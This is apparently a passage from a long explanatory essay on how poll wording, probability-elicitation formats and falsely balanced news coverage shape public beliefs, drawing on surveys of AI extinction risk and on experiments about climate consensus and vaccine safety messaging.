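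Words such as "moderate" and "significant" come closer to a probability, but people interpret them differently. The median respondent in the Politico poll chose "moderate", which could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The word "could" in the question adds more ambiguity, because a person who answers "almost certain" may mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or that it almost certainly has the power to. If all 17% who gave that answer meant the first and put the chance at 95%, their answers alone would bring Americans' average estimate to at least 16%.

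A yes-or-no question shows even less about how likely people think a catastrophe is. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked people in Britain whether this was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. Hubinger would presumably call it realistic, but so might someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and finds that worrying.

Differences in wording matter a great deal when people compare polls. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers another poll from before the September episode. An early 2026 YouGov survey, published in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned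 about technology's effect*, included a question about technology in general. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, described an open question that doesn't mention AI, in which participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years.

| Source | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
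| Anadolu Agency, on the Politico poll | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Android Central | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Three most likely causes of human extinction | 24% named AI |

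Headlines based on different rows would give different impressions of the same public. The polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so the gaps don't measure the effect of wording alone. Still, anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also worry that some technology will, so concern about "a technology" should be at least as high as concern about AI. Yet it was 32 points lower than the concern about AI in the Quinnipiac poll. Some of that difference may be a real rise in concern during 2026, and some probably comes from Quinnipiac's softer phrase, "potentially threaten", since a threat to survival need not end in extinction.

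Jain's poll also shows that people can think extinction likely without making AI a priority. Only 6% of the voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off the list, so about one in fourteen of the 27% who thought it likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters as a whole. Those who left it off may think governments are powerless, or may care more about this year's rent than about a danger with no date. Some may have said "likely" to express a dislike of AI rather than to make a forecast.

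### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Asking people for a probability is more precise than asking whether they are concerned, but their answers depend on the elicitation format, meaning how researchers ask for the probability. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found this when they surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the forecasters. They first asked for percentages, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI. The AI figure looked sensible because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

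In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", this time after giving ten examples of events and their probabilities. The examples included a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning in their lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The median respondent put extinction by 2100 at 1 in 15 million, and extinction caused by AI at 1 in 30 million.

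Two per cent is 1 in 50, so the second answer for AI was 600,000 times smaller than the first. No news event or argument that appeared between the surveys could plausibly explain such a change.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number a person has just seen. The list included values of X in the hundreds of thousands and millions, which may have made a very large X seem normal. But the median probability given for AI was only a third of the newborn's chance of becoming president, so respondents did not simply pick a number from the middle of the list. They may have judged extinction by comparison, reasoning that it must be less likely than becoming president. On that view, the examples helped people express what they already meant, and the original 2% was just a way of saying "very unlikely".

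The response format alone could also have produced the difference. Many people answer percentage questions in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero, 1%, is 1 in 100. The "1 in X" format has no such floor, and people can easily add three more zeros to X. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, one participant suggested that people are used to seeing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 0.1% in one format and one in a million in the other, giving answers that differ a thousandfold while holding the same opinion.

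The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their survey can't separate the two effects. Another participant proposed an experiment that could separate them. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events written as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in "1 in X" after seeing common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car crash (1 in 100). If the examples are responsible, the first group should give tiny numbers and the second should answer around 1 in 100. If the format is responsible, the results should be reversed. Comparing both groups with people who saw no examples would show whether each factor had some effect.

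An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the team had given this framing effect little thought and that its size had surprised them. The institute had a project under way on low probabilities, which the employee called very little studied. The institute also listed better methods for eliciting low-probability forecasts among the topics it wanted to study in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about plans for a successor to the tournament.

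The format could also distort expert estimates. The employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views before the tournament, and on superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic in the same discussion pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, the AI experts' 3% for extinction would become 0.003%. Testing experts in both formats would settle this. Until then, part of the reported gap between experts and the public could come from how researchers asked the question.

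### Which answer is closer to the truth?

Neither answer has been scored for accuracy, but the smaller one is hard to accept when compared with a better-understood danger. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid has about a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. The survey's median for extinction from all causes combined was 1 in 15 million, one-fifteenth of Ord's figure for asteroids alone. If Ord is even roughly right, those respondents greatly underestimated the risk of extinction in general.

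This doesn't show that 2% is right for AI. The percentage format may raise answers as much as the odds format lowers them, and the agreement with experts could be luck. People with a strong interest in the subject also give far higher percentages. Before a Harvard University event in March 2026 about a book that warns of extinction by AI, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, and the 89 participants had chosen to come, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

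The college graduates gave AI a similar share of the total risk in both formats. Their median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds, even though their estimates of the risk itself differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought.) Those shares aren't far from expert opinion. In 2026, the median LEAP expert attributed to AI about 30% of the risk of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity if AI progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. Members of the public seem better at comparing dangers than at estimating how likely each one is.

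### Where the public is calmer than experts

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The public gave it a 35% chance, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the institute's summary includes only the experts' figures, so the 2022 survey remains the closest comparison for a disaster of that size.

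Superforecasters gave lower estimates than AI experts when asked about extinction in a 2022 survey, but higher ones for this event, and both groups' estimates for it were far above the public's. If such an event happens before 2051, the median superforecaster thinks there is an even chance that it comes by 2035, which implies roughly a 35% chance by that date. The public gives the same probability of it happening by 2050.

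The threshold may explain part of the gap, since a single airliner crash could meet it. People who hear "major harm from AI" may picture a rogue machine or a terrorist attack. The forecasters most often expected harm from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation ranked lower. An ordinary AI failure that kills 50 people through a power grid or hospital network seems more likely than the scenarios in the news, though it is less memorable.

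The public's 35% is more likely to be too low than too high, because the educated public trailed the forecasters by a wide margin in the tournament and both groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress. The experts' estimates may still be too high. This question will eventually have an answer, and disasters of this size may happen often enough to test whether people learn from them.

### Is the public too alarmed or too calm?

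Many people seem too alarmed if they use words like "likely" and "almost certain" in their usual sense. More than a sixth of Americans chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll, and more than a quarter of Jain's voters called extinction likely, but even the AI safety leaders' median for this century was 25%. Some experts agree with these respondents, but the expert medians are far lower. However, the pollsters set no date, and an event that is improbable this century could be likely over a thousand years.

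The same public seems too calm about smaller disasters, which is hard to reconcile with its answers about extinction. Anyone who thinks AI will destroy humanity must also think it will kill 50 people. But a majority in the poll that Android Central covered called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely, while the public's estimate of the chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was 35%. These answers could be consistent if respondents expected no serious harm before 2051 and extinction afterwards. It is more likely that many of them expressed a general feeling about AI in the first answer and estimated a probability in the second.

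Most people probably have no settled estimate of the probability of extinction. They produce a number when a researcher asks, and the form of the question largely determines whether it is 2% or one in 30 million. Even so, they may have real opinions about whether AI is moving too fast and which dangers are worse. They can rank dangers without estimating the probability of each. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

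Not having a settled number also affects how people respond to an estimate like Hubinger's. A reader who already believed the risk was 2% could move part of the way toward his 10%. A reader who has never had a figure may adopt his or dismiss it as marketing, and might then give a second expert's figure in the same article as much weight as the first.

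## Does giving both sides equal space distort beliefs about climate change?

Climate change is a good test of whether readers give two quoted experts equal weight, because researchers can compare readers' estimates of scientific agreement with the actual figure. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. If readers finish an article believing that only 60% do, the article has misled them about expert opinion, regardless of how it affects their own views on the climate.

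Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often American newspapers gave both sides equal attention when covering the causes of global warming. They analysed 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming they found in four leading papers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were causing the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and 6% mentioned only human causes.

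In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human contribution. Stories giving both sides equal space became common in 1990, the year the UN's climate panel published its first assessment, so a weakening of the science can't explain the change. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute it to politics, because a small group of sceptics had become prominent and government officials had overtaken scientists as the most quoted sources.

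They also counted 367 stories about what to do, of which 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff call this bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a false balance problem, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because scientists can estimate how much warming a cut in emissions would prevent, but whether governments should force people to make the cut also depends on costs and values. The 53% is therefore better evidence of false balance than the 78%, though neither measures what readers came to believe.

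### Two quotations and an exact count

One possible remedy is to add a sentence saying where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this under favourable conditions. Every participant saw an exact count of the experts on each side, and some also read one comment from each side. The topics were economics and films. Koehler could get real expert verdicts on these, and participants were unlikely to hold strong views about them.

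In the economics experiment, 402 Americans recruited online each read one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had judged. They rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two of the economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. The correct chance for two economists can be calculated from the panel's responses. On the carbon tax, for example, 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed, so the chance is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%.

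| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

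People who read the two comments saw less difference between the high-agreement and low-agreement statements. The comments lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares but made little difference on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. The effect was modest, explaining 2.8% of the variation in answers that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. It was clear when people rated agreement or answered the question about two economists, but it could have been chance when they made the prediction about 20 economists. The comments may mislead people less when the task is to convert one count into another.

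The comments also made participants less able to judge whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Showing the count before rather than after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement. But participants thought there was a stronger basis for policy when the comment agreeing with the statement came first.

The film experiments come closer to measuring accuracy. Participants estimated a review website's overall score, out of 100, for each of ten unnamed films. They all saw how many critics had given positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Koehler ran this design three times, with 195, 300 and 301 people. Each time, those who read the excerpts distinguished good films from mediocre ones less clearly, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants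 had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. In that version, the average gap between good and mediocre films was 30.5 points among people who read the excerpts and 35.1 among those who saw only the counts.

Koehler also measured how far each estimate was from the website's actual score. In the first film experiment, people who read the excerpts were reliably less accurate. In the other two, the differences could have been due to chance, and in the third, people who read the excerpts were less accurate only after Koehler removed four people with unusual ratings. These experiments are therefore better evidence that conflicting comments blur distinctions than that they make estimates less accurate.

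Koehler's results complicate Terzian's account, in which a sensible reader splits the difference because a news story offers little else to go on. Koehler's participants had better evidence, because they knew that 93% of the economists supported the carbon tax statement and that the opposing comment came from one of the 2% who disagreed. A dissenter's good argument may be a reason to doubt the majority's view, but not to think the majority is smaller than the count shows.

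Koehler offers three possible explanations in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016). Readers may picture one person arguing against another and assume the whole profession is split the same way. They may struggle to give a plausible argument less weight when few experts share it. Or seeing experts disagree may make everything about the subject feel uncertain. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

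### Consensus statements and warnings

Megan Imundo of the University of California, Los Angeles, and David Rapp of Northwestern University tested false balance and a consensus reminder using climate change as the topic. Imundo (2021) reports three experiments in which participants read contrarian views either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both versions lowered how much participants thought experts agreed. The contrarian's expertise made no difference, so readers did not discount unqualified speakers. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests that some people presented with two sides prefer the more comforting one.

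Participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and their belief in climate change and perceived consensus rose. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found a weaker corrective effect in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, where telling people how experts were divided removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims had created.

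Koehler found that opposing comments distorted readers' idea of expert opinion even when readers had an exact count of the experts' views. This is compatible with Imundo and Rapp's finding that a statement of expert opinion repaired the damage from contrarian views, because they tested whether the statement helps, not whether it prevents all harm. A reporter who quotes a dissenter should therefore add the count, although readers would probably get a clearer idea of expert opinion from the count alone.

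In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarian scientists equal standing. Before the article, one of these groups read a consensus statement about studies showing 97% agreement among climate scientists, another read a warning that the tobacco industry had staged fake debates to confuse people about what scientists thought, a third read both, and the fourth read neither. The fifth group, the control, did not see the article.

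| What participants read | Perceived agreement among climate scientists | Acceptance of human-caused warming (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.40 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 |
| Consensus information, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 |
| Consensus information and warning, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 |

The balanced article lowered perceived agreement by about five points, with the largest drop among strong supporters of free markets. It did not reliably change acceptance of human-caused warming, trust in climate scientists or support for climate policy. However, Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by McCright and others in which falsely balanced articles did lower acceptance and support. The evidence on belief is therefore mixed.

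The warning brought perceived agreement back to about the control group's level, still 27 points below the true figure. Consensus information reduced the error to 11 points, and adding the warning did not reduce it further. This makes sense because a warning gives readers reason to distrust the apparent balance but doesn't include the actual level of agreement. The warning also lowered trust in contrarian scientists.

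Another possible remedy is to invite speakers in proportion to expert opinion. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested a similar approach in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, using mock television debates about a vaccine. A panel of five advocates of the science and one denier did not detectably reduce the harm to viewers' attitudes compared with a panel of three and three. The lopsided panel should have helped if Koehler's one-against-one picture were the main cause of the distortion. A warning about false balance before the debate did reduce the harm, but the participants were mostly university students, who may be unusually good at applying a general warning to a particular programme.

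### Does perceived agreement change what people believe?

The gateway belief model is a theory of how learning that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change might lead people to believe it too, though it may not convince everyone. In this model, people who cannot judge the evidence themselves take expert agreement as a sign that a claim is true. When their estimate of that agreement rises, they should become more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and more worried about it. Those changes should in turn raise their support for public action.

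van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested this on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. Most of them saw some version of the 97% message in between. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points more than in the control group. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 of a point more belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 more belief that humans cause it. Multiplying along the chain gives increases of about 1.5 and 1.9 points in those beliefs, and about 1.3 points in worry. To find the change in support for action, we multiply each of these by its own link to support and add the results:

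$$1.5 \times 0.08 + 1.9 \times 0.08 + 1.3 \times 0.19 \approx 0.5$$

If every link is causal, a message that moves perceived agreement by almost 13 points moves support for public action by half a point on a 100-point scale.

The links may not be causal. Van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned the messages, but not the changes in perceived agreement that followed. People who became more worried for some other reason may have raised their estimate of scientific agreement to match. An experiment can therefore find an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the estimated effects of each link, even when people who saw the message are no more supportive of climate policy than people who did not. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) note in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* that some studies have found this pattern.

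Rode and colleagues also ran the test closest to ordinary journalism. In a pilot with 472 students and four articles, people who read an article with consensus information estimated scientific agreement at 87%, compared with 83% for those whose article left it out and 80% for those who read nothing. For the main study, with 1,048 Americans, they added two sentences on the scientific consensus near the end of a real news story about climate change raising the price of beer. The added sentences raised perceived agreement about as much as stating the 97% figure alone did, but neither changed other climate attitudes.

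Tests in many countries have found a similar pattern. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) had 10,527 participants, who initially put scientific agreement at 85% on average. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the typical reader above roughly 68% of the control group. Belief that climate change is real rose by only 0.06 standard deviations, belief that humans cause it by 0.10, and worry by 0.05. The researchers found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus*, another multi-country test by van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues, also found increases in both perceived agreement and belief in human-caused climate change.

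Critics further objected that such messages had circulated for years while public understanding barely changed. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that past campaigns reached too few people and had to compete with growing misinformation. Critics also warned that the message might harden opposition, because people reject information that threatens their politics. In the experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, however, Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats. In the 27-country test, people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists also changed their estimates more, largely because they had started with lower ones.

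Consensus messages might still annoy people without making them more sceptical. Rode (2022) discusses an experiment in which these messages provoked reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed, which was associated with lower support for climate policy. But the experiment's overall effect on support is unknown. Van der Linden and others reply that reactance matters only if it changes people's eventual views. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, report that large experiments and meta-analyses have found no evidence of backfire.

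Logemann and colleagues also tested the model in the opposite direction, by looking at what happens when people's estimates of scientific agreement fall. In one of two experiments they reanalysed, which had 755 American participants, people who saw a misleading petition against the consensus put scientific agreement at 63%, compared with 72% in the control group. Belief, worry and support for action also fell slightly. The paper cites weaker results from Germany, where consensus messages raised estimates of agreement but didn't shift other climate attitudes, perhaps because Germans already accept most of what the message would lead them to believe.

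The gateway model's best-supported claim is therefore its first step, that telling people what experts think corrects their beliefs about expert opinion. Their own beliefs change much less, and their support for policy hardly changes after one message. False balance probably follows the same pattern, which would explain why Cook and colleagues found that it lowered perceived expert agreement but didn't reliably change anything else.

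### What applies when experts really are divided

Almost all of these experiments measured perceived agreement or belief in a settled fact. The main exceptions, Koehler's question about two economists and his film scores, did not involve the probability of a future event either. Participants in the climate studies did not have to judge whether a danger was 1% or 10% likely.

The finding that opposing comments can override a count of expert opinion probably applies to AI. People judge expert opinion about AI from much the same material, and most, much like Koehler's participants, have no settled estimate of their own. In the 27-country test, people less familiar with the consensus message responded to it more strongly. So quotes from two professors, or a count of what their colleagues think, may influence readers more on AI than on climate.

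Whether the pair of professors misleads readers about expert opinion depends on what they are disputing. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers split roughly evenly over whether the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is at least 10%. That division looks more like Koehler's minimum wage question, where opposing comments did little to distort readers' view of expert opinion, than his carbon tax question. But most respondents in Field's survey thought that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If two guests debate whether the subject deserves any concern at all, equal time will probably make expert opinion look more evenly split than it is. A reporter could fairly give both sides equal space on whether the chance is at least 10%, but should still tell readers how many experts think the risk deserves concern.

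The 97% figure, the share of scientists who accept one claim, also has no simple equivalent for AI. AI surveys give the share of researchers who put the probability of an event above some level, so readers have to keep two percentages apart. Someone told that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe might remember that half of them expect one. Even readers who understand the survey result learn less from it than from the climate figure, because AI experts' estimates rest largely on judgment.

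An accurate count of expert opinion may also be less persuasive when the majority is smaller. The 27-country test included a version of the message which added that 88% of surveyed UN climate report authors consider climate change a crisis. This version did not increase belief, worry or support more than the 97% message alone, and the researchers suggest that 88% may not have been high enough to convince people. Logemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that 80% of scientists agreed, instead of 98%, reduced support for environmental policies. A count for AI would usually show less than 80% agreement. It could therefore correct readers' view of expert opinion but also lower their concern, if they wrongly take disagreement about whether a risk is 1% or 20% as a sign that there is no danger.

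Warnings transfer worst to debates about AI risk. In their warning, Cook and colleagues compared the climate debate to a trick by the tobacco industry, which is defensible when nearly all the relevant scientists are on one side. Before a debate between LeCun and Yampolskiy, the same warning would teach people to distrust a genuine disagreement, and it might lower their trust in whichever speaker they took to be the contrarian. If a warning is used there at all, it should tell readers that the editor chose two people from opposite ends of the range and that most experts' estimates lie between them.

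## Does giving both sides mislead people about vaccines?

Giving both sides can mislead people about vaccines or inform them, depending on the question. Decades of studies have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, so a reporter who gives both sides of that question presents a refuted claim alongside its refutation, which is false balance. The vaccine does have side effects. Some children get a rash or a fever, and a few have something worse, such as a seizure. Reporting these harms alongside the vaccine's benefits gives patients the information they need to decide.

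### The autism claim beside its denial

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. The articles presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated topic. The balanced article left readers less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

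The pair used the same design with 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought experts were less certain too, and were less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children. The effects were broader than in the climate experiment by Cook and colleagues, where only perceived expert agreement reliably fell. Perhaps a small doubt matters more when people are deciding for their own child and waiting seems safe.

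Neither experiment measured a probability. But the evidence shows no link, so any reader who becomes less sure of that has moved away from the evidence. The experiments can't show whether the balanced format caused this shift, because the balanced article also contained arguments for a link that the denial-only article left out. Some readers may have found those arguments persuasive.

Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. In 2002, British news media covered both sides of a dispute over the MMR vaccine, although the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the vaccine throughout. According to the Open University's *MMR and the media*, the share of survey respondents who thought there was equal evidence on both sides rose from 39% in April to 53% in October. Other things may have contributed to the rise.

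Dixon, Clarke and colleagues later tested a remedy they called "evidentiary balance", in which the reporter covers both claims but also tells readers which one the evidence supports. Their results suggest that this strengthens readers' certainty that vaccines are safe, effective and unrelated to autism.

Telling people only how many experts agree may be less dependable. Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, had 1,020 Germans read a debate in which a science denier attacked a vaccine for an invented disease, "dysomeria". Some participants first read that experts agreed the vaccine worked, some read a science advocate's rebuttal, some read both and some neither. In the full sample, none of these messages made the denier less convincing or raised intentions to vaccinate as predicted. The predicted pattern did appear among participants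 who passed a check that they had taken in the message. Kause and Schmid had not planned that analysis, and people who pay attention may differ from others in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the message works when people notice it.

### "Not ruled out"

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines, where it had previously told readers that there was no link. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* records that the agency now wrote that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The CDC added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

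KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most people were uncertain, rather than convinced of anything false, when the CDC changed its website. It also reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism.

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the old and new statements on 2,989 American adults. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, one group read the old statement, another read the new one and a third read neither. People who read the new statement judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccinations, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to think in terms of conspiracies. The effect was similar whatever their politics. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) quotes the researchers'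 conclusion that the old statement tended to reduce uncertainty and promote vaccination, while the new one did the opposite.

The new statement gives readers almost no information about the size of the risk, although it looks like an honest disclosure of uncertainty. "Not ruled out" is true of both a one in ten chance and a one in a billion chance, and no study can rule out every possible effect. Suppose researchers follow a million vaccinated children and see no cases of some rare harm. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about three in a million. So the study leaves open any rate up to roughly that level, and a study ten times as large would leave open rates up to a tenth of it. The calculation is harder for a condition that also occurs without the vaccine, as autism does, but the upper limit still never reaches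 zero.

It was understandable that some readers became more worried. Health agencies usually mention a possibility only when they think it is serious, and an agency that withdraws a firm denial seems to have learned something new. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, a co-author of the study, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where there is broad consensus can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers accept openness about uncertainty but want officials to present it in the context of everything known on the subject.

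The same phrase appears in arguments about AI. "Scientists cannot rule out that AI will cause human extinction" is true, but it is equally compatible with the lowest and highest expert estimates. Since no body of studies has refuted the possibility for AI, a reader who becomes more worried may be right to do so, but the sentence doesn't indicate how much more worried they should be.

### Telling people about real side effects

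When vaccines do cause harm, officials are tempted instead to play it down. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers urged health authorities to publish everything known about the new vaccines. Some expected openness to change people's beliefs about the vaccines and so raise uptake. According to *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, others wanted to protect public trust in science or simply thought openness was right.

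*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague, reassuring messages with transparent ones that disclosed either positive or negative features of a vaccine. The study tested more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, using nationally representative samples and preregistered analyses. Disclosing negative features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in health authorities. The vague messages did not raise acceptance, and they led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* goes further, reporting that vague reassurance lowered acceptance.

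In Böhm's experiment, by contrast, people who read about uncertainty trusted the agency less. One likely reason is that the CDC's new text accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, which Petersen's messages had no reason to do. Another is that admitting a known drawback is a sign of honesty because it goes against the speaker's own interest, whereas casting doubt on a refuted allegation is not. The effect of openness on trust therefore seems to depend on what officials are open about.

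Disclosing uncertainty may also protect trust when conflicting information appears later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half read a confident version and half read one that acknowledged uncertainty, and then all of them read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident version. The difference in intention was 0.34 standard deviations, which means the typical person in the confident group had a larger drop than about 63% of people in the other group. With so few participants, the true difference could be as small as 0.12 or as large as 0.56.

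*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them (265 people) said that what scientists and politicians had told the public about COVID-19 made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of this group, about 91% blamed incomprehensible messages and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including harms and uncertainties. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and those who already distrusted the authorities may blame secrecy because it sounds like a respectable reason. Still, their answers fit Petersen and colleagues' finding that vague reassurance reduces trust.

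### Four clots in a million

Now imagine a real but very rare side effect. A vaccine against a winter illness causes four serious blood clots in every million people who receive it. (The figure is invented, but the order of magnitude isn't. For the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, the reported rate in the European Union was one in 100,000, or ten in a million.) A reporter interviews two people:

> Ms C, 34, spent three weeks in hospital with a blood clot after her injection. Mr D, 61, had his injection the same morning and went back to work with a sore arm.

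The article gives one sentence each to a vaccinated person who had a clot and one who didn't, and both stories are true. No reader will conclude that half of all vaccinated people get clots, but someone with no other information might guess one in a thousand, which is 250 times the true rate. The article also leaves out the risks of the illness, so readers can't weigh them against the risk of clots.

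A table of the kind health researchers call a fact box gives both:

| Per million older adults, over one winter | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for the illness | 2,000 | 400 |
| Deaths from the illness | 100 | 20 |
| Serious clots caused by the vaccine | 0 | 4 |
| Deaths from those clots | 0 | 1 |

Per million vaccinations, the vaccine prevents 1,600 admissions and causes four clots. A reader who guessed one clot per thousand would expect 1,000 clots and think the decision was close. Absolute numbers correct that impression, but they don't always favour vaccination. If the illness is a hundred times less dangerous to people in their twenties, a million vaccinations in that group prevent 16 admissions and fewer than one death, but still cause four clots and one death. A healthy 25-year-old who declines the vaccine after reading those numbers has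 not misunderstood them.

In *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*, 430 Americans who had passed a comprehension test read a fact box like this one and rated a vaccine against dysomeria, the same fictitious illness that Kause and Schmid used. In the fact box, 48% of unvaccinated people exposed to the virus caught the disease, compared with 38.4%, 9.1% or none of those vaccinated, depending on the version. Fever affected 16.8% or 33.6% of people after vaccination, compared with 4% after a placebo.

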